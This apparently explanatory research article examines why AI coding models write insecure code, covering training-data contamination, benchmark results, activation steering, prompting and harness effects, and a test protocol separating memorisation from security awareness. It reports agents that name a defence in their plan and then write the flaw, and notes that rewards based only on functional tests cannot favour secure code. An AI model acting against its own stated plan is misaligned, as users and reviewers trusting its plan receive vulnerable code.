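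The team also asked eight chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot, to write a file server without outside libraries. Each chatbot wrote ten programs, and 76 of the 80 were vulnerable to path traversal. When the team asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable.

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the many copies have contaminated the models. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Joining the folder to the requested path is the simplest way to write a file server, so a model could make the same mistake without having trained on this pattern. The study also doesn't count fixed copies to compare with the vulnerable ones. Its scanner marked 33,436 files as safe, but many of those only contained the same keywords.

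### Nothing marks the old code as replaced

Starlette's commit history shows that `commonpath` replaced `commonprefix`. A collection that stores only files loses this information, so a model trained on it gets both checks as examples of Python code, without any sign that one corrects the other. Dates and version numbers in a file may give a hint, but many files contain neither.

When a project fixes a flaw in a file, copies of that file in other projects often keep it. The most popular project in Akhoundali and colleagues' study had more than 5,200 forks (copies of the whole project made by other GitHub users), and the researchers think most of them are vulnerable too. A model may therefore train on one repaired file and thousands of unrepaired copies.

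Public discussion doesn't always make clear which version is right either. In 2012 a programmer commented that the 2010 code was vulnerable. Another repeated the warning in 2014, but someone else tested the code and said it was safe. The same argument recurred in 2018. The researchers think the people who called it safe had tested it with a browser or with curl, which normally remove the dots. A model that learns from this discussion is trained on both the warning and the mistaken reply.

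Jahanshahi and Mockus propose automatically replacing old files with their newest versions before training. This would remove many known flaws from the data, but they did not train a model on the updated files to see whether it would write safer code.

### A warning may not carry over to new code

An advisory usually names a product and describes an attack in prose. A feature request mentions neither the flaw nor the attack, and reads more like the start of a tutorial. A model may be able to explain CVE-2023-29159 when asked about it, yet fail to use that information when asked for a file server.

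No study described so far tests this directly for security advisories. The closest evidence comes from research on facts that a model learns in one order and cannot use in the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Some facts gave the name first and others the description first, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

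When a fact gave the description first, the model answered questions containing the description with the right name 96.7% of the time. When a fact gave the name first, the model never produced the name from the description, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Another of their experiments is closer to the security problem because it used instructions. Models from the Llama family trained on instructions in one of two forms:

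- "Answer [question] with [answer]"
- "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"

When the researchers then asked the questions, models trained on text that put the question before the answer were right more than 80% of the time. Models trained on the same information with the answer first were right less than 7% of the time. In use, a model receives the question first. An advisory that describes a flaw before mentioning the feature it affects therefore has the less helpful order for a model that starts from a request for the feature.

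The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so their difficulty was in retrieving the fact from training rather than understanding it.

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. The paper also reports that training on text in both directions reduces it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training method, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

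These experiments involved names and short answers, and the models are now old, so they support only an analogy with security advisories. The analogy should be strongest for obscure flaws that appear in only a few databases. It is weak for famous ones such as SQL injection, because many tutorials put the warning beside the code.

### Functional tests cannot reward a defence they do not check

After the first stage of training, developers usually train models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for good results. For programming tasks, a convenient measure of success is whether the code passes its functional tests. A reward based on those tests would miss a flaw like CVE-2023-31146 in Vyper.

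Vyper is a language for smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control money. It stores a list as its length followed by its items. Before reading an item, a contract compares the item's position with the length and cancels the operation if the list is too short.

Vyper's compiler, the program that translates a contract into instructions for the blockchain, used to write a list's new length before copying the new items. GitLab's *CVE-2023-31146* (2023) gives several examples of the effect. A simplified version of one looks like this:

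```python
self.prices = [10, 20]
self.prices = []
self.prices = [self.prices[0], self.prices[1]]
```

The second line sets the list's length to zero but leaves the old numbers in storage. The third line should fail because it tries to read two items from an empty list. With the flawed compiler, the length changes to two before the checks run, so they pass and the contract recovers the old values, 10 and 20. In other contracts, the same mistake can let one function read data left behind by another. GitLab gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10.

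The repaired compiler copies the items first and then stores the length:

```python
ret.append(copy_bytes(dst_, src_, len_, max_bytes))
ret.append(STORE(dst, len_))
```

Haynes points out that swapping these two lines brings back the flaw, but the project's functional tests all still pass. If a model were rewarded for passing those tests, both orders would get the same reward, so training would not make the safe order more likely. A defence that sometimes made a functional test fail, perhaps by rejecting unusual but valid input, would get less reward than no defence.

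Haynes writes about testing finished code, so applying the point to training is an inference. Developers of the leading models do not publish all the tests they use as rewards, and some developers may include security tests.

Models trained on functional tests can still get better at writing secure code. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the Vyper task, and across SusVibes, the share of working code that was also secure rose from 29.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That increase could come from security training or from a better general understanding of code.

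### Which types of flaw do models avoid?

If models tend to write the most common code, they should do well where ordinary code already includes the defence. SQL injection is a good example. The first line below lets a visitor slip commands into a database query through the name, and the second does not:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
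```

The safe version is just as short, and database tutorials commonly teach it. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models avoided SQL injection in 83% of the relevant tasks. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gives models 80 short programming tasks and checks the results with its own scanner. The other three rates were:

- 87% for choosing secure cryptographic algorithms
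- 15% for preventing cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script
- 12% for preventing log injection, in which an attacker uses line breaks to add false entries to a program's log

Theori, another company that sells security testing, also found few of the classic injection flaws in new applications. For *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, it had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 27 small applications. Only 3 of the 196 flaws it found were injection flaws, a group that includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting. SecurityWeek reports that five coding agents tested by the company Tenzai also generally avoided flaws where good practice is well established.

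The most common problem in Theori's small applications, accounting for 71 of the 196 flaws, was a missing limit on how much work a visitor could make the server do. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that preventing such flaws requires knowing how many requests a system should handle (*The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*). That number often isn't in the code, so a model can't find it by reading the project.

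### Why do agents fail at injection in existing projects?

Endor's results on SusVibes seem to contradict this. Compagna reports that the 13 combinations of model and harness tested in February and March 2026 had an average secure pass rate of 5.9% on the 70 injection tasks. The best, GPT-5.4 in Codex, reached 17.1%.

Some of the difference comes from how the two companies measure security. Endor's 5.9% is a share of all tasks, including those where the code did not work. The 13 combinations completed about 54% of all tasks on average. If they completed injection tasks at the same rate, about 11% of their working code for those tasks was secure, which is still far below 83%.

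"Injection" also covers different things. Endor follows the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks, which counts cross-site scripting as injection. Cross-site scripting is the most common weakness in SusVibes and one of the two types that models handle worst in Veracode's tests. SusVibes includes only features that human programmers once got wrong.

The remaining difference probably depends on how much of the defence a programmer can see and write in one place. To prevent SQL injection in a new application, a model only has to write one database call correctly, and a well-designed library does the rest. Many SusVibes tasks come from the libraries and frameworks that other programs rely on for protection, such as Jinja and Django. In these tasks, the agent has to write the defence itself and may need to know how distant parts of the project use the result. For example, the line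 that displays help text in Wagtail's form builder doesn't show who writes that text or whether a setting allows HTML.

Theori's results fit this explanation. Besides the 27 small applications, Theori tested a large content management system that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Injection flaws made up 17% of the flaws in that system (41 of 238), compared with under 2% in the small applications. Flaws that let users reach data they shouldn't made up 28%, compared with 11% in the small applications. Theori suggests that a model can easily check who owns one post, but is likely to miss a few places when the same rule applies to hundreds of requests.

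This comparison rests on one large application, which started from existing code. Theori also checked its findings against the code without testing them in live attacks, and it calls its explanations hypotheses.

How local a defence is cannot fully explain whether models include it. Preventing log injection takes only one step, removing line breaks from the visitor's text before writing it to the log, yet models omit this step even when the whole task is a single function. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that Veracode attributes the models' poor results to the difficulty of following data through several functions, but that does not explain the mistake in single-function tasks.

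The evidence comes from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, an October 2026 study by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues from Ruhr University Bochum. In its Python samples, the models wrote the visitor's message straight into the log. A likely reason is that most programmers do the same, so there are few safe examples to learn from. That would fit the account that models tend to produce the most likely code, although the researchers did not count examples in training data.

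Models do better when the language or library makes the safe choice the normal one. Some of the study's tasks ask for code that checks whether a signed login token is genuine. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go code accepted signing methods it should have rejected, but only 4% of the working Python code did. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the method before it will read a token, so the models' Python code almost always specified it.

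### Which flaws have newer models learned to avoid?

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three successive releases from each of seven model families, including smaller versions of some models. They used CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five languages, and had each model attempt every task 100 times. The prompts did not mention security. They tested the code by attacking it instead of relying on a scanner.

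CWEval's tasks cover general types of weakness, not particular CVEs, so the results show which habits have changed. The table describes the newest models.

| Type of flaw | Result in the newest models |
|---|---|
| Making a server send requests to the wrong place | Less common than in the first release in every family |
| Cross-site scripting | Gone from OpenAI's main model and much rarer in Google's, DeepSeek's and MiniMax's; still present in nearly all working code from Qwen |
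| Path traversal | Much rarer in the main models from OpenAI and DeepSeek; present in at least half of the working code from every other model |
| Injection into XPath, a language for searching XML files | Gone from OpenAI's models and rare in the main models from Moonshot and Z.ai; still common in those from Google and DeepSeek |
| Log injection | Present in nearly all working code |
| Adding false headers to a web server's reply | Present in nearly all working code, except from OpenAI's main model |

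Secure pass rates rose from the first release to the newest in every family. As with Checkmarx's figures, the gap between the functional and secure pass rates understates this progress. Google's gap barely changed between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its functional pass rate rose from 69% to 94%, so the secure share of its working code rose from roughly 55% to 70%.

Newer models have also introduced flaws that their predecessors avoided. In one task, models had to write a function that searches a text for a pattern. Older models used a plain text search, while the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small language for describing text. Regular expressions can do more, but an attacker can write one that takes an extremely long time to run. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated another flaw, which lets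 visitors run their own code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro brought it back.

CWEval has only one or two tasks for some types of flaw, so a change may reflect a particular task and not the whole type. Most of the models are newer than CWEval and may have trained on its tasks. This could exaggerate the improvements but cannot explain why log injection remains so common.

Veracode's tests show progress too, but most of it is recent. TechRadar reports that the average security score rose from 56% to 62% in an update after the July report, mainly because models got better at preventing cross-site scripting. They hardly improved at preventing log injection.

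The article says that the score for cross-site scripting "rose to 18%", which is only three points above the earlier 15%. If each of the four types has the same number of tasks, that rise would add less than one point to the average. The score probably rose by 18 points instead, which would account for most of the improvement.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol now share the highest score in Veracode's tests, at 73%. Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025, although TechRadar gives the previous record as GPT-5.5's 68%. The best score has therefore risen by only one point in about a year, and most of the recent progress comes from other models catching up.

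Better results on short tasks do not yet carry over fully to existing projects. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code in 13% of its attempts on CWEval, which uses short tasks, and in 47.5% of its tasks on SusVibes, which uses existing projects. Every model family in the Bochum study got better at preventing a server from sending requests to the wrong place, but in the larger codebases that Wu and colleagues used, only 2% of attempts at such tasks were both functional and secure.

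## Does the model know about the flaw, and what makes it use that knowledge?

Models usually answer well when researchers ask them about security directly. The best ones can pick out the repaired version of real vulnerable code almost nine times out of ten, but they avoid far fewer flaws when they write code themselves. Reminders, planning steps and reviews reduce the number of flaws, so models sometimes have the necessary knowledge and don't use it. But in existing codebases, agents often write the flaw even after researchers tell them which type of weakness to avoid. Many of these failures are probably due to a lack of skill, because naming a defence is easier than building it correctly.

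### Can models recognise the safer version?

*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition without asking models to write code. It uses functions from MegaVul, a collection of code from before and after real CVE fixes. Each of 14 models saw both versions of 500 C and C++ functions and 500 Java functions, in random order, and answered only "A" or "B".

One pair comes from MiniUPnP, a networking program. The function copies a network address, and the two versions differ in one condition:

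```c
if(dest != src)                  /* before the fix */
if(dest != src && src != NULL)   /* after the fix */
```

Without the second condition, the program tries to copy an address that may not exist, and an attacker can use this to crash it.

The researchers tried two prompts. One asked which version the model preferred, without mentioning security, and the other asked for the more secure version. The table shows how often seven of the models chose the fixed code.

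| Model | C/C++, security not mentioned | C/C++, security mentioned | Java, security not mentioned | Java, security mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 87.8% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.8% | 89.0% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.2% | 79.8% | 73.8% | 83.0% |
| Codestral 2508 | 68.0% | 60.8% | 64.6% | 58.0% |
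| Mistral Large 2512 | 48.0% | 54.8% | 48.8% | 58.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 75.6% | 77.7% | 74.0% | 77.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's first score was 86.4%, which means it could tell which version was better for about 73% of the pairs, if it guessed on the rest and got half of them right. Yet when the same model wrote code for SusVibes in Claude Code, only 10% of its working solutions were secure. The tests cover different languages and flaws, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

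Mentioning security added only two or three percentage points on average. Most models already preferred the fixed version, perhaps because presenting the two versions together reveals which code matters. In the MiniUPnP pair, the model only has to prefer the version with an extra check, whereas a programmer writing the function for the first time has to notice that a check is needed. Some models may also have memorised the published fixes.

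### Can models repair flaws and explain the rules?

Repair is harder than choosing, because the model has to write the defence. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, asked openly available models to fix insecure code, and they succeeded in 77% of cases. In a common type of failure, the model removed the insecure code without adding the right defence. For example, a model might replace an outdated method of protecting passwords with another unsuitable one.

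In the same study, models writing code from scratch avoided some flaws more reliably than others. Every sample that stored passwords used a strong method, but 5 of the 12 samples that ran a system command with a user's input used an option that can let the user add commands. Rashidi scored the code by searching for secure and insecure patterns without running it, so these results are approximate.

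*SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review with its own experiments, tested models' knowledge more broadly. It turned 456 rules from two standard guides to secure programming into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to follow it and when it applies.

The researchers tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the smaller open model Qwen2.5-14B, and two versions of Qwen with extra security training. Average scores ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the model and the guide. The models scored lowest on explaining why breaking a C or C++ rule creates a vulnerability. The extra security training did not improve the scores much, and one trained version did slightly worse than the original on web security.

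Patir and colleagues then compared knowledge with performance on two coding benchmarks, CWEval's short tasks and BaxBench's web applications. Across ten models, those that knew more tended to have higher secure pass rates. The rank correlation was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both measures. With only ten models, the BaxBench correlation could plausibly be due to chance. More capable models may also do better on both the knowledge and coding tests without one ability causing the other.

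The researchers report that secure pass rates were on average 48 percentage points below knowledge scores on CWEval and 73 points below on BaxBench. These figures overstate how much knowledge goes unused, because a secure pass rate also falls when the code doesn't work. Qwen2.5-14B built a working application in only 12.8% of BaxBench tasks, so its secure pass rate could not have exceeded 12.8% however much it knew about security. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a much smaller gap remains when only working code is counted, since 71% of that code was secure on CWEval and 65% on BaxBench.

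### How often do agents name a defence and leave it out?

In early work cited by *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Khoury and colleagues found that ChatGPT could discuss potential vulnerabilities but still often wrote code that was open to attack.

Kabanov's study for Checkmarx found something similar in 2026 models. Lagonsin reports that the models could often identify the right defence when asked directly. In some SusVibes runs, an agent named the exact defence in its plan but still wrote code with the flaw.

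It isn't clear how common this was. Lagonsin mentions "several audited cases", and Checkmarx refers only to "the analyzed failures". Neither says how many cases Kabanov audited or how they were chosen. The audit shows that agents sometimes fail to carry out their own security plans, but it can't support Checkmarx's broader claim that the models "know, but still ignore".

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) describes the same problem. In the logs of runs where agents had introduced a vulnerability, the agents had often acknowledged the risk.

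*SecureVibe* measures how closely planning and results are related. Wang and colleagues examined SusVibes runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B, and recorded whether the agent planned a defence, wrote one and tested one. They then calculated how strongly each step correlated with passing the security tests:

- planning a defence: 0.285
- writing a defence: 0.469
- testing a defence: 0.199

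Planning predicts success only modestly. Writing a defence should predict it better, since the security tests check whether the defence works, but the correlation is still only 0.469. Agents must often have written defences that failed the tests, or passed the tests without writing a defence that the researchers recognised.

The gap between reasoning and code may be wider in small models. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The models wrote C++ functions from 166 sections of real requirements documents, explaining their reasoning before each function. They did this once with the instruction "Write C++ code" and once with an instruction to write secure, defensive code.

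The secure prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7% to 18%. The share of functions with a recognisable check, such as a test for missing data, rose from 23% to 39%. But at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check did not contain one.

The prompt increased the models' reasoning about security by about 10 percentage points for requirements that involved security and 11 points for the others, so it did not help them find where security mattered.

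These results are weak evidence about leading models. More than a quarter of the functions were placeholders, and most of the programs didn't compile. The researchers also detected checks by searching for certain patterns in the code, which can miss unusual checks.

### Do models register a flaw internally?

A model's written reasoning may not show everything that influences its code, so researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers that represent each token as it passes through the model's layers. If secure and insecure code produce consistently different activations, the model has some internal representation of security, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

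Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for such a representation in six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They showed each model pairs of code samples that differed only in security and recorded its activations as it chose the secure or the insecure one. They then subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = (average activations for secure choices) − (average activations for insecure choices)

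The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. When Llama 3.1 processed a function that protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method, the activations for some tokens pointed strongly away from *v*, and when it processed a secure version, some pointed strongly towards *v*. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often aware of flaws as they write them.

This conclusion may be too strong. The researchers measured the activations for each token after it was already in the code, so a model might have recognised MD5 as insecure only after writing it, without having considered a better option first.

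Their second experiment is more informative because it changes what the model writes. They added *v* to the model's activations at one layer while it was writing, a technique called steering. The secure pass rate rose in all six models, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. The largest increase was in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from 52.8% to 60.3%. The smallest increase could be due to chance.

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to ten common mistakes in using encryption libraries, such as predictable keys and outdated algorithms. They made 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, each pair containing an insecure program and its secure version, and calculated how each repair changed the activations of five open models.

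The repair directions for the same mistake in different languages had an average similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For different mistakes in the same language, the average was 0.10 to 0.13. The models therefore represented the type of mistake more consistently than the language.

Lu and colleagues also found one direction for each model that the different repairs had in common. Adding it while the model wrote code raised the share of programs that avoided the mistake by 5 to 15 percentage points. This still helped when the researchers left a type of mistake out of the data they used to find the direction.

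Steering is good evidence of unused knowledge because a single direction can't contain instructions for ten different repairs in four languages. It can push the model towards secure code in general, but the model still has to supply the details, such as which algorithm to use. But the increases are modest, and the models tested are much smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models such as Claude and GPT because they can't access the activations.

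### What does a security reminder change?

Researchers can use prompts to test closed models for unused knowledge. A general reminder to write secure code contains no information about the flaw, so if the reminder makes a model add the right defence, the model probably had the knowledge already.

The arrows in the table show the change from each study's ordinary prompt to each intervention. "Self-criticism" means the model reviews and rewrites its own code. SusVibes' ordinary prompt already includes a general reminder, so its two rows show the effect of help beyond that reminder.

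| Model and tasks | Intervention | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48 programming tasks | Reminder | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% | 92% → 99% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, CWEval | Reminder | 84.9% → 82.4% | 60.5% → 72.3% | 71% → 88% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, CWEval | Self-criticism | 84.9% → 59.7% | 60.5% → 57.1% | 71% → 96% |
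| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, BaxBench | Reminder | 52.6% → 53.8% | 34.2% → 38.3% | 65% → 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SusVibes | Agent lists likely weaknesses first | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% | 21% → 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SusVibes | Researchers name the weakness | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% | 21% → 27% |

The clearest gain from a reminder is GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's on CWEval. Patir and colleagues report that 20 tasks that had failed their security tests passed after the reminder, while 6 that had passed then failed. In most of the 20, the model had already written working but insecure code, so it evidently could write the defences those tasks needed but had left them out.

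Security instructions can also make a model break the feature it is building. In one CWEval task, the program had to run a command that lists files. After criticising its own code, Qwen2.5-14B replaced the command with another way of listing files, which prevented an attack but gave the wrong output. In another task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a better encryption method, and the test could no longer decrypt the result.

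This is why the two measures of security can give different impressions. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, nearly all of Sonnet 5.5's working code was secure after a reminder, but the model wrote less working code, so its secure pass rate rose by only 1.2 percentage points. SecGent, the system the paper proposes, reached a secure pass rate of 93.3% with the same model and almost no loss of working code.

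Kabanov also found that telling agents to follow security best practices improved their results on SusVibes by only 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

More detailed instructions have a larger effect on new applications. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote specifications for 100 web applications, from simple tools to systems with many types of user. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as using parameterised database queries and never storing secrets in the code.

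With the extra paragraph, automatic scanners reported about 35% fewer problems per application, and the improvement was similar for both agents. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half.

The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside libraries listed in the applications. It included a request for secure logins and sessions, and agents often added these even to applications without user accounts. The extra libraries led to more warnings about published flaws. Claude Code's median time to build an application rose from 180 to 350 seconds.

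Andročec did not confirm that attackers could exploit the reported problems, so the 35% reduction is in warnings, and the change in real vulnerabilities may be different. The experiment is also a weaker test of unused knowledge than one with a general reminder, because the paragraph specified which defences the agents should use.

A prompt can also reduce one kind of flaw while increasing another. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports that asking for "production-ready" code reduced flaws caused by unstated security rules from 24.2% of runs to 6.1%. The same prompt raised flaws caused by insecure instructions from 8.3% to 25.0%.

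### Do planning and review work better?

Kabanov got larger gains from adding whole steps to the agent's work. Before writing code, the agent made a threat model, a description of how someone might attack the feature and how to stop them. In a further test, the agent also reviewed the finished code for security problems. Checkmarx gives these results for SusVibes:

| Method | Secure and working solutions |
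|---|---|
| No security step | 24–36% |
| Threat model before coding | 43–49% |
| Threat model and later review | 47–56% |

The lowest result with a threat model is 7 percentage points above the highest result without one. The agents wrote the threat models themselves, so much of the improvement probably came from knowledge they already had.

Some of the improvement may have had other causes. Checkmarx calls the later results "cumulative". If this means a task counted as solved once any attempt had succeeded, extra attempts alone would have raised the figures. Copied fixes could also have contributed more than in the baseline runs, because an agent that had just named the flaw in a threat model would know what to look for.

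Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment (the "agent lists likely weaknesses first" row in the earlier table) but found a much smaller gain. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose likely weaknesses from a list before writing each solution, its secure pass rate rose by less than 3 percentage points. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Kabanov's models were newer and a threat model includes a plan of defence as well as a list of risks. But Zhao and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful with Kabanov's larger figures.

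Sources disagree on how much computing the extra checks need. Checkmarx says the threat model brought the total to about twice the tokens needed for the code alone, and the review brought it to about 2.5 times. Lagonsin reports computing costs "four to five times higher" for the extra checks. Lagonsin may have added the two Checkmarx figures, which would count the tokens for the code twice, or used a different measure.

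Checkmarx's figures are probably the better guide, because the company reports the cost of each step and explains what it measured. Checkmarx also sells security tools, so it has little reason to make self-review by agents look cheap.

Setting reasoning effort to its maximum did not make Kabanov's agents more secure, and they produced half as many working solutions. Checkmarx describes this as a spot-check and does not explain the drop. If the agents ran out of time or steps, the result would be weak evidence about whether longer reasoning helps when they can finish.

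### How much does the harness matter?

The same model can write more secure code in one harness than in another. In Endor Labs' tests, Claude Fable 5's secure pass rate was 19.6% in Claude Code and 25.7% to 29.1% in Cursor, depending on how many recalled fixes Compagna excluded. Even the smaller gap exceeds the usual uncertainty in each score.

Zhao and colleagues compared three harnesses on the tasks that all three had completed. On average across four models, 23.3% of the solutions were secure in SWE-Agent, 20.1% in OpenHands and 17.4% in Claude Code. The order varied by type of flaw.

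Patir and colleagues found a much larger effect when they moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini from a single prompt to the Codex harness. On CWEval, the secure pass rate rose from 60.5% to 91.6%, and the share of working code that was secure rose from 71% to 95%. On BaxBench, the secure pass rate rose from 34.2% to 41.8%.

The harness did not give the model any results from the security tests. Patir and colleagues think the harness helped because it let the model read files, run its code and work on a whole project. The study did not test each part of the harness separately, so the built-in instructions may also have contributed. In either case, the model could write many more defences than it did when answering a single prompt.

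### Is the problem attention or skill?

If a model names a defence but its code still has the flaw, it may have left the defence out or implemented it incorrectly.

In the Starlette case, it is easy to confuse not knowing about the flaw with failing to use that knowledge. Suppose an agent plans to "make sure the requested file is inside the permitted folder" and then uses `commonprefix` for the check. The plan is correct, and the agent has followed it according to its understanding of the function. A reviewer who saw only the plan and the failed security test might conclude that the agent had ignored its own advice.

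Patir and colleagues found both kinds of failure. In one task, models had to write code that adds a user's text to a header in a web server's reply. An attacker can add false headers by including line breaks in the text. SafeCoder, one of the security-trained versions of Qwen, added a check, but it tested only whether the text was valid UTF-8, a standard way of encoding characters. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack still worked.

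In another task, SafeCoder put a visitor's text into a web page with no protection. That looks more like a failure to apply knowledge, because models can usually explain why such text needs escaping.

Across their experiments, the researchers counted 287 cases where working code appeared to follow the relevant security rules but was still vulnerable. In 1,100 cases, the code was secure without following the rules they expected. The counts are approximate because two language models made most of these judgements, but they show that naming or recognising a rule is a poor substitute for testing the code.

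The best evidence for a lack of skill comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with SusVibes. They told Claude Sonnet 4 which CWE to avoid, so the agent didn't have to notice the risk for itself. With this hint, 75 of its 103 working solutions (73%) still failed the security tests, compared with 84 of 106 (79%) without it.

The agent may still not have known where in the code the danger was. It also had trouble choosing the right type of weakness. When it had to pick likely weaknesses itself, it chose about seven per task, although most tasks have only one. Its choices included 67% of the correct types when its solution was secure and 56% when the solution worked but was insecure. Identifying the right type made success more likely, but agents often identified it and still wrote the flaw.

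Drawing the model's attention to security seems to help more in short tasks. In the CWEval and Sonnet 5.5 experiments, a simple reminder removed more than half of the insecure results among working solutions. In SusVibes, which has longer tasks, naming the exact weakness removed only a small share. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits the earlier evidence that models do better when they can write the whole defence in one place.

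A direct test would be to tell the agent exactly which defence to use and where to put it. Any remaining flaws would be failures of skill, and the reduction in flaws compared with an ordinary prompt would show how many came from not noticing the risk or not knowing what to do about it. None of the studies described here separates the causes this way.

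## How can memory be told apart from security awareness in a test?

Suppose an agent rebuilds 70% of a set of flaws that became public long before its training cutoff. If its training data included the fixes and advisories, this shows that exposure to them was not enough to prevent those flaws, but not that it had no effect. The agent might rebuild 90% of similar flaws that became public after the cutoff, in which case the fixes and advisories probably helped. Or it might rebuild only 50% of the newer flaws, perhaps because it copied remembered code in the older tasks.

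Equal rates would not rule out memory either, because a model may copy flawed code in some tasks and recall fixes in others, and the two effects can cancel out. SusVibes cannot be used for this comparison with current models, because its tasks come from collections of fixes that date from 2024.

A test therefore needs to include newer flaws for comparison and other checks where memory and security awareness should give different results. The table lists the protocol's six steps and what each explanation predicts.

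| Step | If the model copies flawed code from memory | If the model recalls the published fix | If the model is aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare matched tasks from before and after the cutoff | More flaws where the flawed code is old | Fewer flaws where the fix is old | Similar results for old and new |
| 2. Ask about each flaw separately | Its answers say little about the code it writes | It can explain old flaws but not new ones | It recognises old and new flaws, and avoids those it recognises |
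| 3. Compare the probabilities of the flawed and fixed code | It prefers the flawed text, but less so after renaming | It prefers the fixed text, but less so after renaming | It prefers safe code whatever the names |
| 4. Rename and restructure the code | Fewer flaws | More flaws | Little change |
| 5. Search the training data | More flaws where there are many flawed copies | Fewer flaws where there are many copies of the fix | Little connection with the number of copies |
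| 6. Clean the workspace and repeat the runs | The same flawed text recurs | The same details of the fix recur | The code varies but the protection works |

A real model may do all three in different tasks, so testers should look for a pattern across the steps. Steady results alone do not show awareness, because an agent that habitually writes the same flaws will also produce steady results.

### Matching old and new tasks

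Testers should match the older and newer tasks by type of weakness, difficulty and project. For example, they should pair an older path traversal flaw in a web framework with a newer one, ideally from the same framework. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for repairing vulnerabilities, groups flaws by how many lines, separate blocks and files the fix changed. Testers could use the same counts as a rough measure of difficulty, but a flaw with a small fix can still be hard to spot. Starlette's fix changed a single word in the check, and its programmers had missed the problem for years.

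The harness has to stay the same too. In *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 42% of vulnerability repair tasks with the Terminus-2 harness and 28% with Claude Code. A change of harness could easily hide an effect of memory or be mistaken for one.

Even well-matched newer flaws may be harder than older ones. Programmers and scanners may already have removed the easy ones, and the types of flaw change as software changes. To check, testers can run the same tasks on a second model trained after both groups became public. If that model also does worse on the newer group, the newer tasks are probably harder.

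### Which dates matter?

Testers should sort the tasks by the date when the fix first became public, rather than by the publication date of the CVE record. A record usually appears after the fix and the details are already public, as Dozono, Engesser and colleagues point out in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* Starlette's fix, for example, was public about two weeks before its CVE record.

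The flawed code is usually much older than the fix. If a flaw became public a month after the cutoff, the model may still have trained on the flawed code. A simple comparison of flaws from before and after the cutoff therefore measures the effect of fixes and advisories, but not the effect of flawed code. Sorting the tasks into three groups separates the two:

| Group | Flawed code became public | Fix became public |
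|---|---|---|
| Old code, old fix | Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff |
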